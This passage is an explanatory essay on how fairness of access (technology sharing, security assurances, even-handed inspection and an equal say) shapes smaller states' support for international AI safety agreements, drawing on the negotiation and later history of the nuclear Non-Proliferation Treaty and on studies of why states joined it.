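# How fairness of access shapes smaller states' support for international AI safety regimes

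## What is fairness of access, and why would a safety regime need smaller states?

Agreements that restrict a dangerous technology usually impose different obligations on different states. A few states already have the technology, and the rest promise not to acquire it, or to use it only for approved purposes and under inspection. Fairness of access concerns who may still obtain the technology or its benefits, on what conditions, and what the states that keep it owe the others.

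The best-known case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a pledge by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Its members still argue about whether the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain. Countries have the same argument over the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, in the UN talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), and now over artificial intelligence.

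A safety regime for AI would consist of treaties, bodies and shared rules by which states restrain dangerous AI development. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt work on AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 computing operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and moves advanced chips into sites that inspectors can visit. For most governments, joining such a regime would mean promising not to develop AI that they cannot yet build, and admitting inspectors to verify this, so they would naturally ask what they get in return.

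### Who the smaller states are

In these bargains, a smaller state is one without a leading position in the restricted technology, largely regardless of its territory or population. India and Brazil are smaller states in AI, for example. A state can also be smaller in one technology but not in another. The NPT recognises France as one of five nuclear powers, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats it only as a boundary case. The French developer Mistral AI trains general-purpose models, but with less compute (the specialised chips and data centres that advanced AI needs) than the study's cut-off. Scholars have not agreed on what a "middle power" is, so any list of such states is partly a matter of judgement.

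Many smaller states belong to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. They often speak through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states that began outside both Cold War alliances and issues joint positions on arms control, or through the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of developing countries at the UN. Their joint statements hide a good deal of disagreement. The G77 usually speaks together with China, one of the two leading AI powers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a classification that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training models, a "Compute South" with chips for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A government in the desert may care most about getting any usable model at all. Malaysia, through which billions of dollars' worth of AI servers have passed, has an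 industry to protect and needs to stay on good terms with an American supplier. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva think tank GCSP, India and many countries of the Global South judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models, the most capable models available, and on what conditions. This is a summary rather than a count of national positions, but it fits what these states say at the UN.

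### Four things a state may call fair

In October 2025 Uganda addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement (2025). Its statement contains four different claims about fairness that people often treat as one.

The first is access to the technology or its benefits. The Movement wants any measure on military AI to leave intact "equitable access" to AI for peaceful purposes, and wants developing countries to receive equipment, technical help and knowledge. It makes the same claim, at greater length, about nuclear energy. The Movement separately seeks protection from states that keep the technology. It asks the nuclear powers for a legally binding promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. An AI counterpart might be a pledge not to use AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons against states that hold back.

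A third claim concerns the burden of inspection. The Movement wants a "non-discriminatory" protocol to verify the ban on biological weapons, and it wants the nuclear powers to report the number, type and status of their warheads on a standard form, so that scrutiny does not fall only on weak states. The final claim is for an equal say in the rules. The Movement wants states to discuss military AI within the UN "on equal footing" and more of its own nationals to work in the UN's disarmament office. It also objects to the Security Council using its powers to legislate for other states.

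A state can get one of these without the others. For example, it might get cheap AI models under rules it had no part in writing. Access is also the only one of the four that can work directly against the restriction. The Movement insists on every state's right to a full nuclear fuel cycle, and the plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The chips that run a medical model can likewise help train a dangerous one. Security promises, even-handed inspection and votes do not create this conflict, though the leading states have other reasons to withhold them.

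### Degrees of support

A government can support a regime in stages and stop at any of them. Voting for a text requires the least, since General Assembly resolutions on arms control are not binding. Signing a treaty announces an intention to join and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification, often after a vote in parliament, legally binds the state. Implementation requires the most, because the state must pass laws, file declarations, train customs officers and let inspectors in. If other members later propose stricter rules, the state must decide again whether to accept them.

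The gaps between these stages can be wide. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. Brazil and Egypt ratified it but have held out against the tougher inspection protocol that the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced in 1997. So the claim that a concession "won support" is of little use unless it specifies the stage. An offer of technology might persuade a state to ratify a treaty but have no effect a decade later, when the leading states want more intrusive inspections.

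### A simple joining condition

A short inequality helps to keep the pieces apart. A state joins if

p × B + S − C > O

where

- B is the benefit that the agreement promises, such as technology, money or training;
- p is the chance, as the state judges it, that the others keep that promise;
- S is the security it gains because other states accept limits too;
- C is the cost of restraint and inspection;
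- O is what it expects from staying out.

This condition is only a rough aid to reasoning, because its terms have no common unit and a government does not decide as a single calculator. It does show how a promise's credibility trades off against its size, which negotiators' speeches tend to blur. Rearranged, the condition reads p > (O + C − S) / B, which gives the credibility the promise must exceed for the deal to be worth taking. If, with invented numbers, B is 10, S is 3, C is 5 and O is 4, the state joins only if it thinks the promise has a better than 60% chance of being honoured. Doubling the promised benefit to 20 lowers that figure to 30%. A leading state that doubles its offer but halves its credibility therefore makes the deal no more attractive.

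The four kinds of fairness affect different terms. Access raises B, security assurances raise S, and an even-handed inspection system lowers C. A say in the rules mostly affects p, because a state with a vote on the budget or the governing board can respond when deliveries stop.

The leading states can also lower O without changing the left-hand side, by threatening sanctions or cutting off supplies to states that stay out. This makes the historical record hard to interpret, because a state that signed an unfair treaty may have found it fair enough or may have had no good alternative. I expect the difference to show later, when states implement the treaty or consider stricter rules. The inequality also ignores the possibility that a government may refuse a deal that would benefit it because it finds the ranking of states humiliating, and it doesn't capture how S and O both change as neighbours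 and rivals decide whether to join.

### Whether an AI regime needs them

AI is far more concentrated than these diplomatic numbers suggest, which is the main reason to think smaller states can be ignored. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data, puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

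There are also few developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. It also attributes 50 of 2025's notable models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so the counts are rough, but no plausible recount would change the order.

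American control also extends beyond American territory. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. This is a first estimate from public data, but if it is roughly right, Washington could regulate much of the computing in other countries through the firms that run it, without a treaty.

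On this view, an agreement between China and the United States would accomplish most of what a safety regime needs to. The two governments agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither step sets limits on AI yet.

An essay accompanying MIRI's draft treaty gives the most detailed version of the small-group argument. American firms design most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them, and South Korean and American companies supply the memory. A coalition that controlled this supply chain could deny chips to outsiders, whose existing stock would wear out and become outdated. It would not need to persuade Kenya or Peru, but it would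 need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, none of which leads in frontier models. So even this argument depends on a few smaller players, although they are rich and have factories that nobody else can replace.

The opposing argument is that countries left out of a deal could undermine it. Scher and colleagues emphasise the two great powers but hold that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if only the United States paused, and that the next actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China paused without global enforcement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which the NATO states and China sign, weaker states do not, and one of the non-signatories buys enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. Because the fastest frontier data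 centre so far was built in about four months, Finke recommends that signatories be able to leave on four months' notice. A holdout could therefore cause the agreement to collapse by starting to build a data centre, even if it never finished a model.

There is evidence that hardware moves to wherever the rules are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls; the median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Developers sometimes take their work abroad instead of importing chips. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to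 train models in data centres there and take the results home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

I think this evidence is weaker than it appears, because it comes from the United States' attempt to cut off China's supply of chips. A treaty that bound both countries would include China, the largest buyer of diverted chips. But enforcement would still depend on third countries' customs officers and company registers. Chips were diverted through Southeast Asia despite American rules, and American officials could not stop this by themselves.

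There is less evidence that AI talent moves in search of laxer rules. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but this does not show that anyone chose a country for its weaker regulation. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push development towards jurisdictions with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this warning as part of the industry's case against regulation at home. If the warning were sound, it would be at least as good a reason to bring more countries under the rules as to avoid regulating at home.

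The political case for including smaller states depends heavily on the kind of agreement. In a forum that works by consensus, any member can block a decision. The 128 parties to the UN convention that hosts the autonomous weapons talks work this way, and the Non-Aligned Movement regrets in its statement that two successive reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and two of the chemical weapons treaty, ended without an agreed document. But great powers have the same veto, and Washington and Beijing could negotiate elsewhere.

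The other argument is legitimacy. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that, in the UN talks on digital cooperation, the G77 and China demanded "full and equal participation of all States, especially developing countries". Such statements show what governments resent, but they are weak evidence of what those governments would do under a rule they did not help write.

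Much of this disagreement is about whether a regime needs smaller states to agree or only to comply. Scher and colleagues want every country covered, but they expect a coalition led by the US and China to draw in most others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction the reluctant. MIRI's essay goes as far as sabotage and seizing hardware. This approach could work as long as dangerous AI requires many thousands of chips from a handful of factories. But MIRI concedes that every non-member needs costly monitoring, and that small countries may hesitate to join because the costs are large relative to their economies.

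The draft would also forbid any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which universities and mid-sized companies in many countries could afford. Better algorithms also keep increasing what a given amount of compute can do. The fewer chips a dangerous project needs, the less an export ban can achieve, and the more enforcement depends on local authorities in the country where the chips are.

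## What did the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise states that gave up the bomb?

The NPT allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons but not to pass them on. The other members got one article on civilian nuclear technology and another on disarmament, and the UN Security Council separately offered them help against nuclear attack. Negotiators settled most of this wording between August 1967 and June 1968, and many later disputes are about what they left out.

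### How the treaty took shape

The talks took place mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Both brought their allies, and eight members belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Washington put forward a draft treaty in August 1965 and Moscow followed in September. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev recalls in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that neither draft contained an obligation to disarm and that both largely ignored civilian nuclear energy. The two governments were instead arguing about whether NATO could give West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons.

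In November 1965 the UN General Assembly set five principles for the treaty, including an "acceptable balance" of obligations between states with and without the bomb. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by a member of Egypt's delegation, judges the terms on civilian technology and security by that principle. In August 1966 the eight non-aligned states in the negotiations asked in a joint memorandum for concrete steps to end the arms race, either in the treaty or alongside it, and for more help with civilian nuclear programmes in developing countries.

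That autumn the superpowers began to settle the NATO question in private, and on 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the treaty. The ban on spreading and acquiring weapons, in Articles I and II, did not change after that, so the non-aligned states could bargain only over the other terms.

They also had to compete with richer countries for the superpowers' attention. An internal American history of the talks, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified, has a chapter on nine "problem countries" in early 1968. The nine include India and Brazil, but also West Germany, Japan, Italy and Australia. The UN General Assembly (1968) commended the final text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and India and Brazil were among the 21 countries that abstained. Sixty-two countries signed on 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature.

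### Civilian technology: the "duty to contribute"

Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, presented the most influential amendments in September 1967. He argued that states which gave up nuclear experiments should share in the scientific benefits those experiments would have brought them, and he wanted this to be a legal obligation for the nuclear powers. A cable from the Geneva delegation to the U.S. Department of State contains the English text, which the table compares with Article IV as the General Assembly commended it.

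| | Mexico's proposal, September 1967 | Final Article IV, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to civilian nuclear energy | An "inalienable right" of all parties, without discrimination, in conformity with Articles I and II | The same |
| Exchange between states | A right to take part in exchanging scientific and technological information | The same right, an undertaking to "facilitate" the exchange, and the addition of equipment and materials |
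| Help from advanced states | Those able to help "have the duty to contribute, according to their ability" | Those able to help "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| Purpose of the help | Production, industries and other applications | Applications |
| Who benefits most | States without nuclear weapons | States without nuclear weapons that have joined the treaty, with consideration for developing areas |

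The exchange of technology became broader than Mexico had asked for, because Italy pressed to include equipment and materials and Nigeria pressed for an undertaking to facilitate the exchange. But the duty to help was weakened after several suppliers objected. Canada feared that the word "duty" would oblige suppliers to meet every request. Britain's delegate worried that some countries would expect to get for nothing what others had worked hard to produce, and the Americans thought the wording too sweeping. Mexico's delegate, Castañeda, had already conceded that the obligation would be general and that its effect would depend on the will of the nuclear powers.

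Opinions of Article IV differed widely at the time. According to Timerbaev, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the concessions made to win other countries' signatures had got somewhat out of hand. India's delegate saw no binding commitment in the article, and Shaker agrees with a legal scholar who found it weaker than a plain promise "to contribute". The Atomic Energy Commission supported the sceptics' reading in 1969, when it told the US Senate that Article IV did not compel the United States to start costly new programmes or to meet every demand. Since the article names no amount, date or supplier, a poor country can hardly prove that a particular refusal violates it.

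In August 1967 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, made a more definite proposal, that the nuclear powers periodically transfer certain amounts of nuclear material to other states at a reduced price. Delegates praised the idea, but the committee never seriously examined it.

Article IV gives states a right to civilian nuclear energy only if they comply with the treaty's ban on weapons, but the article's second paragraph, on exchanging equipment and materials, does not repeat this condition. Some developing countries concluded that suppliers could not limit exports on non-proliferation grounds. Suppliers replied that this reading contradicted the treaty's purpose.

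Article V promised states without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but the promise turned out to be worthless. In the 1960s American engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear blasts. Because the same devices could destroy a city, the treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from building them. The nuclear powers agreed to share the benefits as compensation, following another Mexican proposal, and to charge as little as possible for the devices. The United States ended its programme in 1973 because of environmental damage and poor economics. No government ever formally asked for the service.

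### Disarmament: a promise to negotiate

The United Arab Republic was the first to propose a separate article on disarmament, in March 1966. The identical drafts of August 1967 still mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which creates no obligations. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018), a collection of declassified American records, states without the bomb feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". In September, Mexico responded by proposing an article that would oblige the nuclear powers to negotiate quickly and in good faith on measures that included destroying their stockpiles and delivery systems.

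The superpowers' next draft, in January 1968, kept the requirement to negotiate in good faith but removed the list. It also required every party to the treaty to negotiate, whereas Mexico's version had bound only the nuclear powers. Sweden then won two additions, which required the talks to aim at ending the arms race "at an early date" and to deal specifically with nuclear disarmament.

Attempts to add more precise commitments failed. At a Warsaw Pact meeting in March, Moscow rejected Romania's proposal that the nuclear powers accept concrete measures within five years. At the end of May, a Soviet diplomat asked the Americans whether they would accept a reference to eliminating existing stockpiles. The Americans objected, and Moscow dropped the idea to avoid delaying the treaty. The superpowers argued that the treaty would itself make everyone safer, and that haggling over particular weapons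 could prevent any agreement.

Article VI requires states to negotiate on disarmament, without setting a deadline or a list of steps. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that governments must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but this was an advisory opinion, which nobody can enforce. The American delegate Arthur Goldberg told the General Assembly in April 1968 that the treaty's survival would depend largely on the success of these talks.

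Two procedural clauses gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage. Members could meet every five years to review how the treaty was working, and after 25 years they would decide whether to extend it. That pending decision gave the nuclear powers a reason to keep their promises, at least until it was made in 1995.

### Inspections on one side

Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all nuclear material in its civilian programme, to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Members with nuclear weapons have no such obligation.

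The superpowers left the article on inspections blank in August 1967, and the dispute that delayed it was mostly with Western Europe. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already inspected its own members, and West Germany resisted a second layer of inspectors. The Soviet Union cared about the article chiefly because it wanted reliable controls on West Germany. The drafters eventually let groups of states negotiate inspection agreements jointly with the IAEA. Industrial countries that feared commercial spying also persuaded them to add that inspections must not hamper economic development. Non-aligned states benefited from that wording too, but they had less influence on it than West Germany, Italy and Japan.

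India, Brazil, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland wanted the nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as other states. President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer three days later. The Soviet Union made none, and its agreement with the agency took effect only in 1985. Timerbaev thinks these voluntary offers helped to refute the charge of discrimination. The offers answered only part of that charge, because inspecting an American power station shows little about a country that may legally make bombs elsewhere, and the IAEA had so little money that it inspected very few sites in the nuclear states.

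### Security: help after an attack

The Non-Aligned Movement still seeks a binding promise of non-use, called a negative security assurance. Non-aligned countries wanted one in the 1960s, but the nuclear powers kept the subject out of the treaty. In March 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a Security Council resolution instead, and the Council adopted it in June, a week after the General Assembly vote.

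In *Resolution 255* (1968), the UN Security Council recognised that it, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if a state without nuclear weapons suffered a nuclear attack. It also welcomed the intention of "certain States" to assist any NPT member attacked in this way. These are positive assurances, meaning that they concern help for a victim, and no government promised to refrain from attacking. The permanent members also kept their veto, so a nuclear-armed one could block action against itself. Ten members voted in favour, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

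On 11 April 1995, six days before the conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT, the UN Security Council made its earlier offer of help more specific in Resolution 984, *Security assurances* (1995). Any state may bring an attack to the Council, which can investigate and try to settle the dispute. A victim may ask for medical, technical or humanitarian aid, and the Council intends to recommend a procedure for obtaining compensation from the aggressor.

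The Council also took note of statements by all five nuclear powers about not using nuclear weapons against NPT members that have none. China's pledge, as summarised by vLex, applied at any time and under any circumstances. The other four made an exception for any state that attacked them or their allies in partnership with a nuclear power. A group of non-aligned and neutral countries had asked for an unconditional and legally binding convention, and the Non-Aligned Movement was disappointed with the result, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Negative security assurances*.

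Ukraine spoke first at the UN Security Council's *3514th meeting* (1995), which adopted the resolution. It had recently agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory after receiving assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia invaded it with conventional forces in 2014 and again in 2022, and neither resolution covers conventional attacks.

Nuclear-weapon-free zones provide firmer promises to fewer countries. Latin American governments created the first such zone in an inhabited region with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in February 1967. Its members ban nuclear weapons from their territory. All five nuclear powers have ratified a protocol that legally binds them to respect the ban and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Article VII of the NPT, added at Mexico's suggestion, protects any region's right to make such a treaty.

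Later treaties cover the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia, but the nuclear powers have been slower to accept their protocols. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement was still asking the nuclear powers to ratify all the protocols and withdraw reservations that weaken them. A protocol binds only the nuclear powers that join it, but it is the nearest thing to the promise that non-aligned states wanted in 1968.

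### Why India refused and Brazil waited

India objected to almost every part of the bargain. Only non-nuclear states had to accept inspections, and the nuclear powers had agreed to no timetable for disarmament. India also wanted to keep the right to build nuclear devices for peaceful explosions. Its security problem was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. China qualified as a nuclear power under the treaty's cut-off date of January 1967, which permanently excluded India from that status. Resolution 255 gave India little protection from China, because Beijing had neither signed the NPT nor taken China's seat at the UN, which Taiwan's government held until 1971. The resolution also promised help only to states that joined the treaty, and a non-aligned government had reason to doubt that Washington or Moscow would risk a nuclear war on its behalf.

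These motives are hard to separate, since an unfair treaty and a dangerous neighbour both gave India reason to refuse. Stronger language on disarmament or technology would probably not have persuaded it to join while China was building up its arsenal. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, and it has never joined the treaty.

Brazil shared several of India's objections. Shaker records that Brazil tried twice to amend Article IV so that all parties could develop nuclear explosives for civilian uses. Its military government saw nuclear technology as a route to industrial development and was competing with Argentina. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy a complete set of nuclear technology from West Germany, including uranium enrichment, and the armed forces later ran their own secret programme.

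Brazil's position changed after civilians returned to power in 1985. The 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and in 1991 Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency through which each inspects the other's nuclear facilities. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. The treaty's text had not changed since 1968, so better terms can't explain much of Brazil's decision. Democracy at home and reconciliation with Argentina seem to have mattered more. But Brazil had not dropped its complaint. Its Congress approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective measures to end the arms race and eliminate their weapons.

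### Stricter rules after 1974

India made its explosive from plutonium produced in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology met in London from 1975 to 1977 to agree on common export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for selling sensitive goods.

NPT members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to another country only if the IAEA inspects those goods. The treaty does not require inspections of the buyer's other nuclear activities, which allowed India, Pakistan and Israel to import some items while keeping other facilities closed to inspectors. According to Shaker, India and Pakistan were the only developing countries with nuclear power stations in 1972, and neither had signed the NPT, so the treaty's promise of preferential access had not yet given any developing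 member a power station.

The suppliers tightened their rules in stages. In a 1978 law, the United States required its partners to renegotiate their nuclear agreements and restricted exports of technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. By 1993, the suppliers had agreed to sell the most important items only to countries that accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. This made treaty membership more valuable, since states outside the treaty lost access that members kept. In 2008, however, the suppliers exempted India from the rule at the United States' request, so India gained access to the world's civilian nuclear market without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons.

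Shaker, writing in 1980, thought the suppliers' guidelines had a legitimate aim and objected less to their content than to how the group had drafted them. The group had worked in secret and without the developing countries, which he considered a violation of the co-operation promised in Article IV. Non-aligned leaders meeting in Havana in 1979 criticised the suppliers' "monopolistic policies", and in 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement still objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries.

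Inspections also became stricter. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had worked on a bomb at sites it had never declared. This led to the IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that allows tougher inspections. A government that accepts it must report on activities such as uranium mining, research and component manufacturing, and inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples.

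Brazil bases its refusal to sign the Additional Protocol partly on disarmament. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also points out that it already accepts inspections by both the IAEA and its joint agency with Argentina. It has commercial and military reasons too. In 2004 it hid parts of its enrichment centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect their design, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. These interests make it hard to know whether Brazil would sign if the nuclear powers disarmed faster. But Article VI gives it a respectable reason to refuse, and signing would add burdens without any new benefit.

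### The price of permanence in 1995

The treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995. After months of American lobbying, the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. The extension came with two further decisions and a resolution on the Middle East, which contained these terms:

- **Reviews.** Conferences would continue every five years, with preparatory meetings in the three years before each one.
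- **Nuclear tests.** Negotiators would complete a comprehensive test ban treaty by the end of 1996. They met the deadline, but the treaty has not entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.
- **Material for bombs.** Talks on banning the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons would begin immediately. No treaty has resulted.
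- **Arsenals.** The nuclear powers would pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons. The United States and Russia made large cuts, but New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.
- **Security assurances.** Members would consider further steps, possibly including a legally binding agreement. There is still no such agreement.
- **Inspections and civilian technology.** Countries would have to accept inspections on all their nuclear activities before receiving new supplies. Members without weapons would get preferential treatment, especially developing countries, and exporters would make their controls more transparent.
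- **Regional zones.** Members would encourage new nuclear-weapon-free zones. African and Southeast Asian governments concluded treaties within a year.
- **The Middle East.** The resolution, sponsored by the United States, Russia and Britain, called for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It does not exist, and Israel remains outside the NPT.

The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 was final and legally binding, but almost all the commitments that came with it were only political. By accepting it, states without nuclear weapons gave up the option of letting the treaty lapse, their best means of putting pressure on the nuclear powers. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement still described the extension as "inextricably linked" to the Middle East resolution, but the movement has no procedure for cancelling the extension on the grounds that the resolution has failed.

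### Two disputes at the 2026 review

In its October 2025 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement asked for deadlines and measurable steps for disarmament, which the drafters had left out of Article VI. It also asked for time at each review conference to question the nuclear powers about their reports, an end to arrangements under which those powers station nuclear weapons with their allies, and a treaty that forbids attacks on nuclear facilities. It warned that another failed review conference was "not an option".

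The 2026 NPT Review Conference met in New York from late April to 22 May and ended without an agreed text, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the final draft forward. He mentioned difficulties in more than one section but emphasized a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States pointed to Iran's refusal to give the IAEA access and information.

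This quarrel was partly about fairness, since Iran complained that nuclear-armed states had bombed sites under international inspection. But it was mainly a conflict between particular governments, and concessions to other members on technology or disarmament would not have settled it.

The older dispute over disarmament had already weakened the draft before the conference ended. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments as the text shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, including criticism of the expansion of arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. The draft also lost stronger language on binding security assurances. Brazil,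 Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the six would have blocked the text. They stressed how flexible states without weapons had been, and the American delegate said Washington had been ready to accept the final draft. Because Viet never put it forward, nobody knows whether other objections would have emerged. Broken promises may not explain all the earlier failures either. According to Timerbaev, arguments over Article VI prevented agreed final documents in 1980, 1990 and 1995. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a conference on the Middle East zone, one of the 1995 promises, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the nuclear power plant it had seized in Ukraine.

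The 2026 draft would have given states without nuclear weapons one modest gain by requiring the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports with other members, in person, at the next review conference, due in 2031. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on strengthening the reviews as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed the proposal and it failed.

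## Did those promises bring states into the nuclear treaty?

The NPT's wide membership is weak evidence that its promises persuaded states to join. By 2021 it had 190 members, and only India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it. The usual explanation is that members accepted a "grand bargain" of restraint in return for technology and disarmament. But most governments had no bomb programme to give up, and many of the rest had a protector who could press them to join.

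Herzog's *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (2025) sorts the scholarly explanations into five categories: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. He stresses that several causes can work at once, and thinks researchers still need to establish which explanations the evidence supports. The categories also overlap. For example, an exporter that offers reactors to treaty members and threatens to withhold them from other states is using both a treaty benefit and international pressure.

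Much of the detailed research concerns rich or strategically important countries. *Negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a volume based on newly declassified archives, notes that little is known about why middle and small powers accepted a treaty that discriminated against them. The question is harder to answer because the treaty offered the same terms to every state without the bomb. Researchers can compare countries with and without alliances, but they cannot compare countries with and without the promise of Article IV. Most evidence about access comes from cases where exporters treated some buyers differently from others.

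### Rivals and protectors

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to pairs of rival states. Each rival does best if it alone has the bomb and worst if only its neighbour has one. Let z be the strength of the rivalry, c the cost of building a bomb, a the reward for joining and d the punishment for staying out. If the neighbour gives up the bomb, a state gets a by joining and z − c − d by staying out and arming. If the neighbour arms, the state gets a − z by joining and −c − d by staying out. In both cases it joins only if

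a + d ≥ z − c

Rewards and punishments add up on the left-hand side, so membership records look the same whether a government joined to get a reactor or to avoid sanctions.

Verdier's model implies that the nuclear powers should rely on the treaty alone for states with little reason to want a bomb, add private deals for harder cases, and punish the few that would demand too many concessions. He puts Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the easy cases. They ratified quickly, and he suspects that some such countries would have settled for much less than the treaty offered.

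He then tests the argument on up to 157 countries, 151 of which had ratified by the time his data end. He uses a Cox model, which estimates how a circumstance changes the chance that a country still outside the treaty will ratify in a given year.

| Circumstance | Change in the yearly chance of ratifying |
|---|---|
| A superpower's formal promise of defence | +71% |
| A long-running military rivalry | −41% |
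| Membership of the Rio Pact, the US alliance with Latin America | −57% |
| More American aid per person* | +4% |
| Higher income per person* | −35% |
| Larger population* | −23% |
| The years 1977–91 (separate version of the model) | −50% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

*One standard deviation above the average.

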